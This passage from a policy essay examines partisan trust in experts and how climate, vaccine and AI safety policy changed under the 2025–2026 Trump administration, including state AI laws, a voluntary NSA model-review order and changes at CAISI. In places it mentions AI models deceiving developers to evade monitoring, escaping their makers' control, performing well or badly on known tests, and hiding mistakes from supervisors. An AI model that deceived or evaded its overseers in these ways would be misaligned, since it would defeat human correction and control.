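Voters in both parties also judge the state of science by which party governs. Pew found that 65% of Democrats fear the United States is losing ground to other countries in science, up 28 points since 2023, while the Republican share fell 12 points to 32%, The Spokesman-Review reported. Democrats had some reason to worry more, since the administration had cut research funding, but it is harder to name an improvement in American science that would explain Republicans' increased confidence.

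Republican voters had not followed their leaders on school vaccine requirements. In spring 2026, 65% of them said parents should have to vaccinate their children against diseases such as measles before sending them to school. The national figure was 77% and has hardly changed since 2021. Kennedy had criticized vaccines for years by then, and 65% of Republicans also supported his cuts to the childhood vaccine schedule. They apparently favored fewer recommended vaccines but still wanted schools to require the familiar ones.

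### What Americans think about AI

Polls on AI cover several subjects that people often treat as one. A voter can hold any one of these views without the others: disliking OpenAI, opposing a data center near home, wanting federal rules on AI, or fearing that AI will escape human control.

A party gap on AI regulation existed before national politicians took clear positions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys, each of about 500 elected officials in counties, cities and townships. The first was in spring 2022 and the second a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two.

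| Local officials who agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Gap | 32 points | 16 points |

The 2022 gap predates the fight over President Biden's October 2023 executive order, so it more likely reflects what Democrats and Republicans think of regulation in general. Over the following year the gap halved, because Republicans moved 25 points toward regulation. A new product that anyone could try seems to have changed their minds without a signal from their party's leaders. Hatz and colleagues caution that other events of that year may have contributed.

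The officials disagreed less about what AI would do than about the government's role in addressing its problems. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to most questions about AI's risks and benefits, and majorities of all the officials expected more surveillance, more misinformation and weaker data security. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Local officials follow politics more closely than most people, so their views are an imperfect guide to voters' views.

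National surveys later found a similar pattern. In 2025, Pew found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, but 54% of Republicans and only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats usually want more regulation than Republicans do, but Trump now led the government that would do the regulating, and trust depended on who was in charge, as it had with the CDC.

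Republicans' and Democrats' opinions of several technology companies diverged after the 2024 election. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual reputation ranking of America's best-known companies, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. By 2026 the difference was 12 points, Axios reported, and it had also grown for Nvidia, Meta and X. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved in the past year. 40% of Democrats expected AI to harm their careers and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans.

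This timing fits the idea that voters follow leaders, since Trump embraced the industry and several of its executives after he returned to office. Democrats may have reacted against that, just as Merkley and Stecula think Republicans reacted against Democratic politicians on climate. But age could explain some of it, because young adults lean Democratic and worry most about losing entry-level jobs to AI.

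Anthropic is an exception. It ranked 15th in 2026, far above OpenAI at 68th, and Republicans' and Democrats' scores for it differed by only 1 point. Earlier that year, it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against using its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Republicans took their opinions of AI companies directly from the president, Anthropic should have become unpopular with them. Perhaps many had not heard of the dispute, or agreed with the company.

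People object to data centers because of electricity prices as well as AI. Axios lists data centers and energy costs among the causes of public unease but doesn't break those concerns down by party. The November 2026 exit polls didn't separate data centers from AI.

People's opinions of AI companies or data centers don't reliably show what they think about catastrophic risk. A Democrat who distrusts OpenAI might fear its models or dismiss talk of extinction as advertising, while a Republican who admires the company might accept its executives' warnings. Many people also have no settled view of the largest dangers. For example, 24% of local officials surveyed said they didn't know how AI would affect the chance of a war between great powers.

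The partisan gap on regulation appeared before the national parties took sides and shrank as the technology became familiar, while the gap on AI companies opened after Trump took a side. Neither gap measures trust in AI safety experts, and there is little sign so far that Republican voters had turned against those experts before Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025.

### Data that would settle the question

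Most of the surveys above used different people each time, so they can't show whether leaders change voters' minds. AI is the best issue for interviewing the same people before and after a leader takes a position, because Republican leaders are still choosing their positions on it.

Suppose researchers had interviewed 1,000 Republicans in August 2026 and again in October, after Trump called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax. In August, 60% thought AI could cause a catastrophe. By October, the share had fallen to 45% among those who had heard Trump's remark and 55% among those who had not. Other news would explain the 5-point fall in both groups, and the 10-point difference between them would be a first estimate of the remark's effect. That estimate would be too high if those who heard the remark had also heard more Republican criticism of AI safety from other sources.

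Researchers could test the effect of experts' conduct during the pandemic by comparing Republican parents whose children's schools reopened in August 2020 with those whose schools reopened the following spring. Both groups heard the same national politicians, so if closures reduced trust in health officials, trust should have fallen further in the second group. Researchers would need to compare parents who had trusted officials equally before the pandemic, because districts that reopened late also tended to be more Democratic.

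Pollsters could now test whether Republican voters follow Trump on vaccine requirements. Harvard's interviewers asked about the requirements in March 2026, five months before Trump signed an order pressing states to loosen them, and could ask the same Republicans again. If support stays near 65%, these voters will have kept their own view against the wishes of a president most of them support. If it falls sharply, with no new evidence about the vaccines, they will probably have followed him.

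## What influence survives a reversal, and who takes it over

When an administration stops taking experts' advice, a state government, a court or another federal agency may continue or begin to use it, and a later administration may be able to restore the experts' influence. How easily either happens depends largely on the law behind the original policy.

### How well each kind of law protects a policy

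Influence is hardest to undo when it is written into a statute, but a statute protects only what Congress put in it, and an administration might not comply. The Trump administration dismissed the people writing the National Climate Assessment even though a law requires the assessment. A court can order an agency to obey such a law only if someone sues.

A president can't revoke a court precedent. Its opponents have to wait for a suitable case and persuade the judges, or persuade Congress to change the statute that the judges interpreted. *Massachusetts v. EPA* has lasted since 2007, but presidents appoint the justices who will decide whether to keep it.

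A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, but repealing an agency rule requires public notice and comment, which takes longer. A future administration would have to go through that process again to restore the endangerment finding.

The testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made with the government outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, although voluntary agreements have no legal protection. Trump's officials still wanted to examine new models, and the companies were still willing to provide them. Such an agreement can survive a change of government as long as both sides benefit, but outsiders cannot enforce it.

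| | Climate science | Public health | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main legal footing | An EPA finding under a 1970 statute, backed by a 2007 precedent | A federal vaccine committee whose advice has legal force; state health codes | An executive order and voluntary agreements |
| How officials undid it | Rulemaking | Dismissals in Washington; new statutes in the states | One signature |
| What continues elsewhere | State limits on emissions | State vaccine rules, interstate alliances and medical societies' advice | State laws on frontier models; federal security tests |
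| What full restoration would take | A new finding, and perhaps a new act of Congress | A new health secretary and committee; new state laws | A new executive order, or a statute that would last longer |

The policies easiest to undo are also the easiest to restore, so Biden's AI reporting requirement could return long before the endangerment finding does.

Public health falls in between. Congress gave the vaccine committee's advice legal force but did not protect the advisers from dismissal, so Robert F. Kennedy Jr. could replace them all and still use the committee's authority.

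### Climate policy in the states and the courts

States can still limit many emissions within their borders. California caps total emissions from power plants, refineries and other large sources, and requires companies to hold a permit for each ton they emit. In April 2025 Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state climate laws and criticized California's program in particular. That September the state legislature extended the program to 2045.

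States have less power over vehicles. The Clean Air Act lets only California write its own emissions standards for new vehicles, and only with a federal waiver, though other states may then copy them. In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions from Congress that cancelled the waivers for California's main electric-vehicle rules. If the courts agree with EPA that the Act doesn't cover greenhouse gases, states could argue that the Act no longer stops them from regulating those gases themselves, which EPA had hoped to prevent. But the courts could still find that Congress left the whole subject to federal law.

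State courts have given climate scientists another audience. In *Held v. Montana*, 16 young people challenged a state law that barred officials from considering greenhouse gas emissions when reviewing projects such as coal mines. Climate scientists testified for them at the trial in 2023. The judge struck down the law because it violated the state constitution's right to a "clean and healthful environment", and Montana's supreme court upheld the ruling in December 2024. State officials could no longer ignore emissions in those reviews. Few state constitutions contain such a right, so scientists can't count on similar rulings elsewhere.

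Scientific societies have had more trouble replacing the federal government's work. After the National Climate Assessment stopped, the American Geophysical Union and the American Meteorological Society invited researchers to publish their work in a joint collection of journal articles. The collection can preserve the research, but no federal agency has to consult it.

### Vaccine advice from outside the CDC

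Medical societies have taken over more of the federal government's role, because states can give the societies' advice legal force. When the CDC shortened its list of vaccines recommended for every child in January 2026, the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule, which kept the vaccines the CDC had moved to narrower categories.

California had prepared for such a disagreement. Under a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, the state uses the federal vaccine recommendations of January 1, 2025 as its baseline. Its health department can change that baseline on the advice of medical societies, including the American Academy of Pediatrics. State-regulated insurers must then cover the vaccines the state recommends. A pediatrician in Fresno can therefore recommend a rotavirus vaccine as routine, and a family with a state-regulated plan won't have to pay for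 it.

States have also begun issuing vaccine advice together. California, Oregon and Washington formed the West Coast Health Alliance in September 2025, and Hawaii soon joined. Several northeastern states set up a similar group. When Kennedy's committee voted in December to drop its recommendation that all newborns be vaccinated against hepatitis B, the western alliance continued to recommend it. California's coverage law gave that advice practical effect.

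The states can't replace the whole federal role in vaccination. Federal law exempts health plans from state insurance rules when the employer pays the medical claims itself, and most Americans with coverage through work are in such plans. The federal government also buys vaccines for about half of American children, through a program that relies on the CDC's committee to choose them. In September 2025 the main trade association for health insurers promised that its members would keep covering the vaccines recommended at that time, but only until the end of 2026.

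Democrats govern most of the states in these alliances. Public-health experts have kept much of their influence there, but a child's vaccine coverage may now depend more on which party runs the state. Republicans could also see the alliances as further evidence that the experts side with the Democrats, even though the states acted because the federal government had changed its advice.

### State laws on frontier AI

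California also preserved some of the influence that AI safety experts lost in Washington. After vetoing a stricter AI safety bill in 2024, Newsom asked a group of academics, whose leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to recommend a better approach. Their report informed Senate Bill 53, which he signed in September 2025.

The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold used in Biden's order. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. Those incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and, in some circumstances, a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had left loss of human control off the federal institute's list of tasks three months earlier.

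New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed Alex Bores's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. This law and California's both have effects outside their states, since people anywhere can read a safety framework that a company publishes for California.

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and he told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept such laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the aim as protecting innovation from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime".

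An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a judge to strike the law down or Congress to override it. State legislators therefore gave AI safety experts better legal protection than Biden had. It is reasonable to argue for one national standard because a small developer might struggle to follow 50 different laws, but this argument applies less well to California's law, which largely spares small developers.

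### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump gave the federal government its own role in examining new models. Executive Order 14409 mainly concerns cybersecurity, including better defenses for government computers and a clearinghouse where companies and officials can share information about software flaws. The part on frontier models, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out this process:

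1. Security officials develop classified benchmarks, meaning standard tests whose contents are secret, to measure how capable AI models are at advanced cyber operations.
2. They set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are "covered frontier models". The director must consult other officials, including the president's science adviser.
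3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

Suppose a company plans to give a covered model to several banks and power companies on April 1 and to the public in May. Government testers could have it from March 2. If they discovered on March 20 that the model could break into a water utility's control system, they could warn the company and the utility. They could not use the order to stop the release, because Trump made participation voluntary and stated that the section did not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

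An earlier draft of Trump's AI executive order asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a short review could miss dangers even in willing companies' models. It also notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's revoked order.

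| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, until officials set another definition | Above a classified threshold for cyber capability |
| Dangers named | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control | Mainly cyberattacks |
| Who decides which models count | The Commerce Department | The NSA director |
| What companies do | Must report training plans, security measures and test results | May give the government early access |
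| Power to block a release | None | None |

Trump's order has one technical advantage. Measuring a model's abilities directly should identify dangerous models more accurately than measuring the computation used to train them, which is only a rough guide to what they can do. AI safety researchers have spent years developing tests of these abilities. But the order's threshold is secret, so outsiders can't check it as they could a published number of operations. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking could also fall below the threshold.

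The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu proposes having federally funded research centers such as MITRE assess the tests, while the government keeps the final decision. These centers already handle classified work and don't depend on AI companies for money. Their review would address the concern about errors without publishing anything useful to attackers, though the process would take longer.

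The process may also be less voluntary than it looks. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, according to Zhang Yaqi of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Lutnick lifted the restriction at the end of the month, once he was satisfied with the company's safety plan. After that, a developer might reasonably volunteer for a 30-day review to avoid a similar order.

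### The framework that the White House did not publish

The White House finished the testing framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials had classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework itself. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would exempt some openly available models.

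In September more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led the effort. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) explains their concern that the largest companies had seen the rules while smaller and open-source developers mostly had not. CBS News (2026) reported on September 10 that the framework was still not public.

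The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later declined to produce the key documents.

Experts can't judge the process without the unclassified document that explains how companies take part. There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, because developers could train models to do well or badly on known questions, and hostile governments could learn which attacks worry American officials. But that is a weak reason to withhold the document.

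### From CAISI to CAISSI

The institute that once gave AI safety experts their clearest position in government has changed its name and lost two directors. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then removed Burns within days. According to Zhang, people familiar with the decision told The Washington Post that Burns was removed because of his past at Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with the company at the time.

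Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, took over the center and resigned in July after three months. His departure left it without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the director of NIST now also serves as its acting director. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation for the resignation, so it is weak evidence of a policy dispute.

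Trump's September 29 order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as the government's preferred term. By October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Trump thinks "super" is more accurate than "artificial" and has called people who don't use the new term "the enemy", but that some agencies still write "AI".

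AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Many safety experts fear that people could not control such a system. Officials may find it harder to discuss that danger now that the government uses the word for a chatbot that drafts letters, but the order doesn't prevent anyone from studying it.

The center has also stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the center from the Associated Press, whose story ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The center's budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, may be part of the explanation, but it had published evaluations before, and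 a lack of money would more likely slow publication than end it.

The center's staff have moved closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would work for Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department made the move necessary. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that staff were informally reporting to the White House.

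Critics worry that political appointees could change or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts to have a real role in policy. Others think the move could bring the center more attention and money.

Both outcomes are possible. The center was never very independent, because it already answered to Lutnick, a political appointee, so the new reporting line matters less than the fact that the center no longer publishes its evaluations. When it published its evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, outside researchers could examine the methods and disagree with Lutnick's interpretation. If the center now finds a serious flaw in an American model, those researchers may never hear about it.

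### The September warnings and the president's response

In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, AI company leaders called for slower development. Trump said the danger was a hoax, but he did not ignore the companies.

On September 29 Trump met technology executives at the White House. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that some of them signed a separate accord on AI that day. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) cites a description of the accord as "morally binding", which leaves no obvious remedy if a company breaks it. By November the administration had not explained how it would check what the companies did.

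Trump's approach resembles the voluntary commitments that companies made to Biden. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also his AI czar, to coordinate federal work to keep the United States ahead. He has also created a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks.

In response to the warnings, President Trump commissioned advice about risk but did not limit development. The warnings came from company leaders, who could get a meeting with him more easily than a university researcher with the same concern. The warnings would have more effect if the council's report led to new requirements.

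### What the November elections changed

Democrats won the House and the Senate on November 3, 2026. From January they will choose the subjects of congressional hearings and most of the witnesses, and their committees can subpoena documents. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, far fewer mainstream climate scientists testified on warming. Democrats can give AI safety experts, climate scientists and vaccine researchers more time to testify.

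They can also demand the testing framework and CAISI's unpublished evaluations, and see classified material in closed sessions. But they can't restore Biden's order, the endangerment finding or the old vaccine committee by themselves, because Trump can veto their bills. Congress could attach a publication requirement to CAISI's budget, but Trump would have to sign that too.

The Senate has more direct power over appointments because it must confirm the heads of EPA, the CDC and NIST. Democrats can reject nominees they consider hostile to the agencies' experts, but they have no vote on members of the vaccine committee or the director of CAISI. A president can also leave an acting official in charge for months. The elections have given the three communities a larger audience in Washington but little new power over what agencies do before 2029.

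### Did AI safety experts regain influence?

The case that they did rests on what the government now does. It has a process for examining frontier models before wider release, which many of these experts had wanted. It forced a leading company to withdraw two models, which Biden's order gave officials no power to do. Trump has also used language that AI safety researchers could have written. His national security memorandum of June 5 directed that AI systems used by security agencies be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service.

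The opposing view is that the government kept the experts' methods and dropped the experts. The NSA, for example, can use tests that AI safety researchers invented without asking them which dangers to test for. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from safety, such as making AI follow human values, to security, such as protecting systems from attack. Zhang reports that CAISI did not play a central role in the June action against Anthropic, and the White House left it off the list of agencies in Gold Eagle, a program announced in July to coordinate work on software flaws.

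The second view fits 2026 better, but only for some experts. Researchers at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic work for companies that saw the draft framework. Technical staff in government may have more direct contact with the president's advisers than before. University researchers and nonprofits, who have the least financial interest in the result, lost the most influence because they can't read the framework or learn what the tests found.

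### Evidence to look for in 2027

The clearest test of whether AI safety experts still influence policy would be a model that is dangerous but not good at hacking. Suppose a new model does poorly on the NSA's benchmarks but repeatedly hides its mistakes from the people supervising it, which AI safety experts would treat as a serious warning. If officials asked the developer to delay the model for that reason, the experts' judgment would be shaping policy. If nobody in government had looked for deception, or officials considered it irrelevant, the government would have adopted only the methods that served its own goals.

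Records of who designed the benchmarks would also help show whether independent experts kept their influence. They could have had considerable influence in secret if, for example, the NSA invited university researchers with security clearances to choose the tests and then followed their advice. Congressional investigators could find out who was involved without publishing the test questions. A list containing only intelligence officials and employees of the three largest developers would support the view that independent experts had lost access.

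CAISI's publications would provide public evidence of whether the center was under political control. It could summarize a model's dangers while keeping the details of an attack secret. Critics would have less reason to fear such control if the center again published findings unwelcome to American companies, and more if it published only evaluations of Chinese models.

The science advisers' report will be evidence of expert influence only if officials act on it. Trump could accept a long list of risks and change nothing. But if the advisers consulted independent researchers, recommended a measure the companies opposed, and persuaded him to adopt it, AI safety experts would have regained influence under the president who had reversed it.
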